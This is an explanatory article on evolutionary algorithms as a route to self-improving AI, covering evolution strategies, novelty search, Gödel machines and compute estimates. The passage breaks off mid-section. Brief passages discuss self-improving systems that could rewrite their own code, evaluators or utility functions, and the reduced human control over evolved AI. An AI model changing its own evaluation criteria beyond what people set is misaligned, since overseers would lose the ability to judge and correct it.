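# Evolutionary algorithms as a route to self-improving AI, and what letting mutation drive progress costs in control

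## What is an evolutionary algorithm, and which parts of an AI system can it change?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that makes varied copies of a candidate solution, scores them, and makes the next round of copies from those that score better. The idea comes from Darwin's account of natural selection. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have used it on problems where a good answer is easier to recognise than to work out, such as timetables, control systems and engineering designs. The candidate can also be an AI system or part of one, such as the weights of a neural network or the program that trains it. Evolution can then improve the AI without a person designing each change. People still choose how to score the candidates, at least at the start, but they may not understand the systems that result.

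### One generation, step by step

A *candidate* is one possible solution in a form that a computer can copy and alter, for instance a string of bits, a list of numbers or a program. The *population* is the set of candidates that exist at a given moment, and the *fitness function* is the score that decides which of them the algorithm copies. Suppose the population is 100 small neural networks, each able to steer a simulated robot, and fitness is the distance the robot walks before it falls over. One generation then goes like this:

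1. The fitness function scores every network by letting it steer the robot.
2. *Selection* copies some candidates more than others according to fitness. The bluntest method keeps the best 20 networks and deletes the other 80. Tournament selection, a common alternative, draws a handful of candidates at random and copies the best of the handful, so a mediocre network sometimes gets through.
3. *Recombination*, which is optional, builds a child from two parents, taking some weights from one and some from the other.
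4. *Mutation* changes the child a little, for instance by adding small random numbers to a few of its weights.
5. Eighty such children join the 20 survivors, and the next generation begins.

Eiben and Schoenauer write in *Evolutionary Computing* that selection improves quality but reduces diversity, while mutation and recombination introduce novelty and restore diversity. If selection is too harsh, one lucky family takes over the population early, and the search uses its remaining computation on near-identical networks. This matters because scoring candidates takes about 99% of the computation in most practical problems.

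Some algorithms also keep an *archive*, a stored collection of earlier candidates that they can breed from again. A network that produces a poor walk now may have a feature that becomes useful only after three more changes, and deleting the network would lose that feature. With an archive, the algorithm can return to the network later and continue its *lineage* (a candidate together with all its descendants).

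### A ten-bit example

The smallest useful evolutionary algorithm has a population of one. In this example, the target is a string of ten ones, but the algorithm receives only the number of correct bits in each string it tries. Each round, it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 0.1, and replaces the parent with this child if the child has more correct bits.

Say seven bits are correct. For a child to fix one particular wrong bit and disturb nothing else, that bit must flip (probability 0.1) and the other nine must not (probability 0.9 each). There are three wrong bits to choose from, so the chance of fixing exactly one is

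$$3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.116$$

or about 12%. Luckier combinations, such as fixing two bits and breaking one, bring the total chance of a gain to about 14%. With nine correct, only one bit is left to fix:

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.039$$

That is about 4%, or one child in 26, and no lucky combinations remain. Roughly 35% of the children are now exact copies of the parent, and 57% are worse. Gains become rarer as the candidate improves because there is less left to fix and more to break.

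The search still needs far fewer tries than random guessing, entirely because it keeps partial successes. Starting from five correct bits, it needs at most about 59 children on average, 26 of them to correct the last wrong bit. Guessing whole strings at random takes 1,024 tries on average.

The same arithmetic works for strings of any length. Theorists call the version of this algorithm that also accepts ties the (1+1) EA, because it has one parent and one child. For a string of $n$ bits with mutation rate $1/n$, *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) shows that each wrong bit has a chance of at least $1/(en)$ of being the only bit to flip, where $e \approx 2.718$. The expected time to finish therefore grows no faster than $n \log n$, so doubling the string's length only slightly more than doubles the work. According to *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011), $1/n$ is the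 best fixed mutation rate for long strings. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) notes that rates far above $1/n$ push the running time beyond any polynomial in $n$. At a rate of 0.5, every child is a random string, independent of its parent.

But counting correct bits is an unusually easy problem, because some single flip always helps. A program with half of a new feature may well score worse than the same program without it. The one-parent algorithm above can then reach the better program only if a single mutation makes all the necessary changes at once. Researchers use larger populations and archives partly to address this problem.

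Most random mutations don't help, and people have wanted better ones since the idea of evolving programs began. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the "child machine" as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of "the kind of mutation which will improve it". He also expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model takes over the experimenter's job of devising mutations. *Digital Genesis* (2015) reports a count of as many as ten people or groups who independently came up with digital evolution in the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary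 programming evolved finite-state machines, very simple programs that step between a fixed set of states, to predict sequences. John Holland's genetic algorithms and the evolution strategies of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel date from the same decade. Researchers began to treat all of these as one field only in the 1990s.

### How this differs from gradient descent

Neural networks today mostly learn by gradient descent. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ performs. The training program computes the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and takes a small step downhill:

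$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. For a network with a billion weights, one such computation yields a billion slopes, which show which way to move each weight and how much the loss will respond. An evolutionary algorithm typically gets only one score per candidate, which shows that one network walked further than another but not which weights were responsible.

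That is a severe handicap where a gradient is available, and Eiben and Schoenauer advise against competing with good numerical methods on smooth problems. But a gradient exists only if the objective is differentiable, meaning roughly that a tiny change in the parameters produces a tiny, traceable change in the loss. The ten-bit string doesn't meet this condition, because a bit cannot change by a thousandth. Neither does the number of tests a program passes, the number of layers in a network, or the wording of an instruction. Evolution needs only a way to copy a candidate, a way to alter it, and a score.

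Evolutionary algorithms and gradient-based methods overlap. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network on rewards for its actions, commonly handles a non-differentiable reward by estimating a gradient from many sampled actions, though the network itself must still be differentiable. Some evolution strategies also estimate a gradient, using the scores of many random variants. The two methods also combine well. Evolution can change the parts that gradient descent cannot, such as the architecture, while gradient descent trains the weights of each candidate before the fitness function scores it.

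### What can be mutated

Almost every part of a modern AI system is a number, a piece of text or a program, so almost every part can serve as the candidate.

| Part | What one mutation might do | How the copy gets its score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Add small random numbers to some of them | Run the network on the task |
| Architecture | Add a layer or remove a connection | Train the new network, then test it |
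| Learning rule | Change a term in the formula that updates the weights | Train one or more networks with the new rule |
| Prompt | Reword an instruction to a language model | Run the model on a set of questions |
| Training code | Edit the program that prepares the data and runs the training | Run the training, then test the resulting model |
| The agent's own program | Change a tool, the memory or the order of steps | Let the agent work through a set of tasks |

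The last row needs some explanation. A *foundation model* is a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that developers build other systems on. An agent is a foundation model plus a surrounding program that lets it act, and a *coding agent* is one that can read, write and run code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls everything around the model the harness: instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Both people and the agent can read and edit the harness, which makes it the easiest part of itself for an AI to rewrite.

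Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give this a compact notation. They write an agent system as $\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$, where $\Gamma$ is the control flow, $\psi_i$ the underlying models, $C_i$ their context (prompts and memory) and $W_i$ their tools. A self-evolving strategy is then a function

$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$$

that takes the current system, a record $\tau$ of what it did and some feedback $r$, and returns a changed system in which any of the four parts may differ. An evolutionary algorithm is one way of building $f$; further training on the agent's own experience is another.

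Researchers have tried evolving most of these targets. *CoEvolve* (2026) lists work that evolves prompts, whole programs, how agents store and retrieve memories, and how teams of agents are organised. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) evolves a learnable optimizer, the rule a search follows to take its next step.

The choice of target affects how much computation the search needs and how many models a change reaches. Mutating a weight changes one network, which may take seconds to score. Mutating the training code affects every model later trained with it, but a fair score may require a complete training run, so researchers tend to use small models and hope that the gains carry over to large ones. People can read an edit to a prompt or a harness, but a mutated network is harder to inspect because it is a long list of slightly different numbers.

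### Improving an AI once, and improving the improver

The ten-bit search ends with a string that is more correct than its ancestors but no better at producing new strings. Similarly, if evolution finds a better image classifier, that classifier is no better at producing new classifiers. *Recursive self-improvement* is improvement of an AI system that also makes it better at producing the next improvement. AI agents already speed up training code, low-level programs that run on AI chips, and the design of other agents, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that the research process behind these gains stays as efficient as before. Recursive self-improvement would change that process too.

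*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes systems by whether a change they keep alters how the next change comes about. By this standard, most program-evolving systems, including AlphaEvolve, are precursors, because their rules for proposing, selecting and scoring changes remain largely fixed. An agent that edits its own code and then uses the edited code to make the next edit goes further, and a system that also rewrites its procedure for making edits goes further still. Evolution strategies have done a very modest version of this for decades by storing the size of the mutation step inside each candidate, so that the step size evolves along with the solution.

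In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets this as a feedback process that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware together. The process does not require a single program that rewrites itself. One example would be evolved training code that produces a better model, which then writes better training code.

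Definitions of self-improvement vary, and the differences matter for control. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version in later improvement. A system that gets steadily worse at improving itself would meet this definition. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish refinement against a fixed, external evaluator from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, the evaluator is fixed, so people can still decide what counts as better.

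*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most demanding design for a self-improving machine. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but it must first prove that the rewrite is useful instead of trying it out. The machine starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. If it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. The machine can even change its utility function if the new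 one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function that people write at the start. Schmidhuber also acknowledges a limitation. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and the machine must skip every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. For real AI systems, that would be nearly all of them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an extra testing tool, which may confuse a coding agent whose model or setup does not suit it, even though adding the tool sounds like an obvious gain. Nobody can prove whether such a change will help, so the paper's system, a coding agent that edits its own code, runs each new version on a benchmark. The results are evidence about the tasks in the benchmark,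 and they come only after the change has been made.

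## Why might evolution find better AI than human designers do?

An evolutionary algorithm needs many trials, gets little information from each one, and offers no proof that a change will help. Natural selection has the same limitations, yet it produced human intelligence. People who expect a lot from evolved AI usually start from this fact. It is good evidence that such a search can succeed, but weaker evidence that it would beat human designers or that anyone could afford it.

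### Evolution has produced intelligence at least once

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two arguments based on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could repeat the process on fast enough computers. Only the second argument favours evolution as a method, because the first applies equally to designing AI by hand.

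Both arguments assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard for evolution to produce. The fact that it evolved on Earth does not show this, because intelligent observers would find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome.

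How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that their room number is ten or lower. What should they believe about how the coin landed?

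Under the *self-sampling assumption*, they should reason as if they were a random draw from all the people who exist. Everyone has a low number after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so the probability of heads is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

The *self-indication assumption* adds that existing is evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, but the low room number cancels this, leaving even odds.

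Under the self-indication assumption, intelligence is almost certainly not extremely hard to evolve, because vastly more planets contain observers like us if it is easy. This outweighs almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on this conclusion, even if the biological evidence made extreme hardness a trillion trillion times as likely. Many people would sooner take this as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about the difficulty, so the evidence has to come from features of Earth's history that observers were not bound to find.

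One such feature is that fairly clever animals evolved several times. Observers must find intelligence on their own line of descent, but they need not find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. So the path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably did not depend on freak luck. Octopuses are no help with the origin of nervous systems, which happened only once, or with the step from clever animals to humans. (That humans have no equals is only weak evidence that this last step was hard, since the first species to take it may prevent others from following.)

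Timing is also informative. Call a step hard if, on average, it would take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Earth may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion. If intelligence required seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finished as early as Earth did would be

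$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^{7} = 0.8^{7} \approx 0.21$$

Shulman and Bostrom report this 21% figure from the economist Robin Hanson. With 100 hard steps, the same formula gives about two in ten billion. The model therefore almost rules out hundreds of hard steps but allows a few, each of which could be almost arbitrarily improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter also used timing to argue that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, because if it typically appeared quickly, it would be odd for it to have taken some four billion years on Earth.

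Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the existence proof still has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support without it. The support is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably also the period that matters most for AI. But they point out that evolution's success does not make it the only or easiest way to produce intelligence. Comparing evolution with human designers therefore requires other evidence.

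### Learned parts have tended to replace hand-designed ones

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes most AI researchers as following a manual path, in which they invent building blocks such as memory modules and attention mechanisms one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually combine them into a general AI. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and doubts that they will combine smoothly, because a block that works well with some may fail with others. He expects combining them to take an effort comparable to the Apollo programme.

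His alternative is an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much of the design as possible. The main evidence comes from computer vision. Programmers first tried to write the whole system by hand, which worked badly. They then designed visual features by hand, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computation to let networks learn everything from the images, and these networks performed better and adapted to more tasks. The same happened in speech recognition and translation. By 2019, automatic searches had also found network architectures that beat the best human designs on two heavily studied image benchmarks, CIFAR and ImageNet.

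Clune wants to extend this to architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. Searching for a learning algorithm involves two loops. In the inner loop, a single learner practises a new task. The outer loop tries many learners and keeps those that learn new tasks best. Natural selection was an outer loop, and animal brains are the learners it produced. The outer loop can be hugely wasteful and still produce a learner that needs only a few examples.

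Environments are the least explored of the three, and Clune thinks they are the hardest. A program that plays against itself can get better and better at Go, but it will never learn to write poetry, because its world contains nothing but Go. Clune and colleagues tried to get around this with an algorithm named POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated robots that cross them:

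1. A robot trains on an easy course until it does well enough.
2. The algorithm copies the course and changes it slightly, for instance by widening a gap.
3. It tests current robots on the new course, and keeps the course only if it is neither too hard for all of them nor too easy.
4. A copy of the best robot moves to the new course and trains there, while the original carries on training where it was.

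Robots often got stuck on a course until POET replaced them with one trained on a different course, which did much better. Nobody had to plan the curriculum. But POET could vary only a few features of the courses, such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never have produced tasks like opening a door or playing chess, however long it ran.

Another experiment from the same group better illustrates what designers might miss. They trained one network to generate training data for a second network that was learning to recognise handwritten digits. The second network learned four times as fast from this data as from real digits. The generated images were unrecognisable to people, so it's hard to imagine that a human designer would have come up with them.

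This is decent evidence that learning beats hand-design when there is enough computation, but much weaker evidence for evolution. The vision networks of 2012 learned by gradient descent, and so did the network that generated the strange digits. Clune himself objects to calling AI-generating algorithms an evolutionary approach, because gradient methods could run the outer loop too. His historical examples are also mostly cases where learning won. The language models that have dominated AI since then only partly fit the pattern. They learn from raw text what programmers once tried to write down as rules, but most of them use the transformer, an architecture that people designed.

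Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near and middle term because they need less computation. He also warned that people would have less control over the values of an AI that such an algorithm produced.

### A search can get stuck because it pursues its goal

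The case for evolution is stronger when following the score leads the wrong way. If someone tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero and selection would have nothing to work with. A *deceptive* objective is worse, because the score does rise, but along a path that ends short of the goal. Both gradient descent and ordinary evolutionary algorithms can get stuck this way.

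Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a way around this problem. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. In the control condition, fitness depended on how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal, so a robot could score well by ending up in one. In the harder maze, a robot had to pass through places with much lower fitness to reach the goal.

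The alternative, *novelty search*, ignored the goal completely. It rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not. The novelty score of a robot $x$ is the average distance between its final position and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, which come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

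The algorithm checked whether a robot had reached the goal, but used the result only to determine when to stop. The two conditions were otherwise the same. A third set of runs selected robots at random.

| Maze | Selection for closeness to the goal | Selection for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 trials on average | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 18,274 trials on average | Solved in 21 of 40 runs |
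| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. Novelty search solved it because once the archive holds many robots that finished in a dead end, finishing there again no longer counts as novel, and the easiest way to finish somewhere new is to get better at following corridors. Novelty search's successful networks were also simpler, averaging about 25 connections on the medium maze, compared with 67 for those that selection for closeness produced.

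Novelty search also did better outside mazes. With a simulated two-legged robot, it produced gaits that covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for selection for distance. Its best gait reached 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Selection for distance tends to discard robots that are starting to develop a walking rhythm, because they usually fall over.

The bottom row of the table shows novelty search's main weakness. With two walls gone, a robot could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search worked in the closed maze partly because the walls limited what a robot could do, and partly because the experimenters chose a useful definition of "different". When they counted two robots as different only if their distances from the goal differed, the success rate on the hard maze fell to 11 of 40. Anyone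 trying to evolve a better training program would have to decide which differences between programs matter, and it isn't obvious how. Lehman and Stanley explicitly reject the claim that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective, and suggest using an objective afterwards to refine what novelty search finds.

Later algorithms combine the two. A *quality diversity* algorithm divides possible behaviours into regions and keeps the best candidate in each, for example the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. A changed copy of the fastest tall robot may be the fastest short robot and replace the current one, so a design that has stopped improving in one region can succeed in another. This is a form of *open-ended search*, which keeps novel candidates as well as the highest-scoring ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own code, keeps an archive for a similar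 reason. But people find it harder to predict the results of a search that has no fixed goal.

### How much computation did evolution use?

All of these methods need many trials, and natural selection had an enormous number. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from 3% to 30% a year. One of her six reference points was an estimate of the computation done by the brains of all animals from the first neurons to modern humans. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

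Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm with some 7,500 connections between its neurons, and that its nervous system performed about $10^4$ FLOP per second. She took the average population to be $10^{21}$ animals and the period to be about 600 million years, which she rounded to $10^{16}$ seconds:

$$10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{16} \text{ s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

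(The period is closer to $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) Nematodes dominate the total because there are so many of them. The seven billion humans alive when she wrote, at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, come to $7 \times 10^{24}$, a little less than the $10^{25}$ for nematodes. Humans also did not exist for nearly all of the period.

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation in AI, was xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Cotra's figure for evolution is 200 trillion times larger. At her rate of $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, the Grok 4 run equals 50 seconds of evolution. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, which is doubtful over so long a period, training runs would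 reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years.

The estimate is very rough. Shulman and Bostrom instead counted neurons, estimating about $10^{24}$ in insects and multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time. Simulating that many neurons for a billion years with a very simple model, at 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron, would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total. A biologically realistic model would multiply this by roughly another 1,000.

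### Could an engineered search be much cheaper?

Artificial evolution could very likely produce intelligence more efficiently than natural selection did, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, so selection often favoured less intelligent animals. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. The same lethal mutations also recurred. Population sizes depended on the food supply, and whether an animal left offspring depended heavily on luck. An engineer could use smaller populations, score intelligence directly with less noisy tests, and raise the difficulty in steps.

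Nobody knows how much compute this would save. An engineered search would have to be about 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than nature to bring Cotra's figure down to the size of the Grok 4 run. Shulman and Bostrom thought nobody could tell whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 5 orders would leave the search far out of reach, while 25 would let it run on far less compute than Grok 4 used.

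Cotra's evidence for large savings in compute includes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and by her estimate evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Its success shows that some methods need far less compute than natural selection, but because AlphaStar learned mainly by gradient descent, it doesn't show that evolutionary algorithms do.

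Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, also objects that the $10^{41}$ covers the animals' brains but not the world they lived in, which a computer would have to simulate too. Simulating the physical world in full detail would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom think a much simpler environment, built to reward reasoning, would work better anyway. That seems plausible, but it depends on somebody working out what such an environment should contain, which Clune considers the hardest problem.

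The selection effect also matters for the compute estimate. Cotra's figure of $10^{41}$ FLOP covers one attempt, on a planet where the attempt succeeded. If only one planet in a thousand gets as far as Earth did, a faithful copy of the process would need about a thousand attempts on average, or $10^{44}$ FLOP. Cotra estimated a chance of about 10% that $10^{41}$ FLOP would be too little with the methods of 2020.

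An engineered search doesn't have to start from a primitive nervous system, though. If it starts from a foundation model, gradient descent has already produced most of the competence, and evolution only has to find improvements. The $10^{41}$ FLOP figure then has little bearing on how much compute the search needs. But the existence proof is also much weaker, because natural selection never improved a system that something else had built.

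## What has random mutation achieved in machine learning?

Random mutation changes a candidate without using any information about which change might help. Since 2025, researchers have used it to improve language models with billions of weights, with results close to those of reinforcement learning. They had long assumed that mutation wouldn't work for large networks because its changes are unguided. Mutation has also produced image classifiers, learning rules and combinations of existing models, though these results usually relied heavily on gradient descent.

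### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* are evolutionary algorithms for lists of numbers, such as the weights of a network. In the version that researchers now use on networks, none of the mutated copies survives. The algorithm keeps one parent $\theta$, scores $n$ mutated copies of it, and moves the parent towards the mutations that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

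Here $F$ is the fitness function, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. $\sigma$ is the size of the mutations, and $\alpha$ controls how far the parent moves.

Take a single weight with fitness $F(\theta) = -(\theta - 3)^2$, which is highest at 3. The parent is at $\theta = 1$, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and two mutations, $\varepsilon = +1$ and $\varepsilon = -1$. The copies score

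$$F(1.1) = -1.9^2 = -3.61, \qquad F(0.9) = -2.1^2 = -4.41$$

and the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.1}\Big[(-3.61)(+1) + (-4.41)(-1)\Big] = \frac{0.80}{0.2} = 4$$

The true gradient is $-2(\theta - 3) = 4$, so two scores recovered it without calculus. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the parent moves to 1.4 and its fitness rises from $-4$ to $-2.56$.

The match is exact because $F$ is quadratic. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that mirrored pairs like $+1$ and $-1$ give the right gradient on average for any quadratic function, whatever the number of weights or the size of the mutations. For other functions, the formula estimates the slope of a smoothed version of $F$, averaged over the neighbourhood that the mutations reach. It therefore still works when $F$ changes in jumps, for example when $F$ is the number of tests a program passes.

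Two scores were enough here because a single weight can only go up or down. In a large network, each mutation changes every weight at once, so the effects of all the other weights blur the estimate for any one of them. If fitness is close to linear over the distance of a mutation, Kaya and Hashemi's result for $N$ mirrored pairs and $d$ weights is

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error of the estimate}}{\text{squared length of the gradient}} = \frac{d+1}{N}$$

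A network with a million weights therefore needs about a million pairs to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes the same problem geometrically by noting that almost every random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the one that would help.

The method's great advantage is that it is easy to run across many machines. Machines that train a network together by gradient descent have to exchange gradients, which contain a number for every weight. With random mutation, each machine only needs to send out its score. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a short seed, so machines that know each other's seeds can rebuild each other's mutations and use the scores to compute the same update.

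In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used this trick to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes with 1,440 workers running in parallel. On most Atari games, they matched A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method of the time, but used 3 to 10 times as much data. Their networks were tiny by today's standards. Experiments in the following years still used networks with a few million weights or fewer, often with populations of 10,000 or more.

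### Language models from 30 mutated copies

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 mutated copies per step. Every copy answers the same questions, always choosing its most likely next word, so any difference in score comes from the mutations. The algorithm converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of the 30, then multiplies each mutation by that number before adding them together. It stores only the mutations' random seeds, so training takes little more memory than running the model.

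The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one answer is $100 \times (6+3) + 50$). Evolution raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it by 17.9 and 21.4 points with the same number of training examples. GRPO generates several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, improved from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution but never exceeded 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

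Later work suggests this comparison was too favourable to evolution. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with two of the same models, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model. The table gives accuracy on Countdown.

| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
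| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead of evolution in seven of eight combinations of model and task, mostly by three or four points. Hoy and colleagues found evolution ahead on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. These differences are smaller than the gap between two studies that tested GRPO with the same model, where it scored 14.8% in one and 56.4% in the other. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, settings or testing method could explain that gap. I think the two methods perform about equally well, and that the quality of the tuning matters more than the choice between them.

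A model with 7 billion weights can be trained with about 30 copies, although the error formula suggests this should be hopeless. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that, with 30 copies, each update moves such a model about $\sqrt{7 \times 10^9 / 30} \approx 15{,}000$ times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Training still works because a trained language model tolerates most of the irrelevant movement. Adding copies shrinks that movement but doesn't change the average size of the useful part of the update. Once the irrelevant movement is small enough to do little damage, more copies add almost nothing. For a 7-billion-weight model learning small Sudoku puzzles, this happened at about 30 copies.

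Dailey and colleagues also found that for much of the training all 30 copies scored worse than their parent, but the parent kept improving. The ten-bit search would have stopped there, since it accepts a child only if the child beats its parent. In so many dimensions, random mutations all have almost the same length, so they do about the same amount of damage. The remaining differences in score depend partly on whether a mutation happens to point slightly uphill, so the weighted sum of the mutations tends to point uphill. Smaller mutations did produce some copies that beat the parent, but training was slower because the differences in score were so small that noise obscured them. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than using all of them.

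### A million mutated copies

Much larger populations were impractical until recently because they required moving too much data through memory. An ordinary mutation of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 16.8 million random numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) has to move all of them through its memory for every copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a kind of mutation called EGGROLL that needs far fewer random numbers. It draws one random column and one random row of 4,096 numbers each, and multiplies them to fill the matrix. The GPU can then do the main calculation with the parent's weights for all copies in one batch and add a small correction for each copy. For billion-weight models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

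Each of these mutations is far more restricted than an ordinary one, but thousands of them added together can change the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the restriction increases the sampling error by only 0.098% for a matrix of this size.

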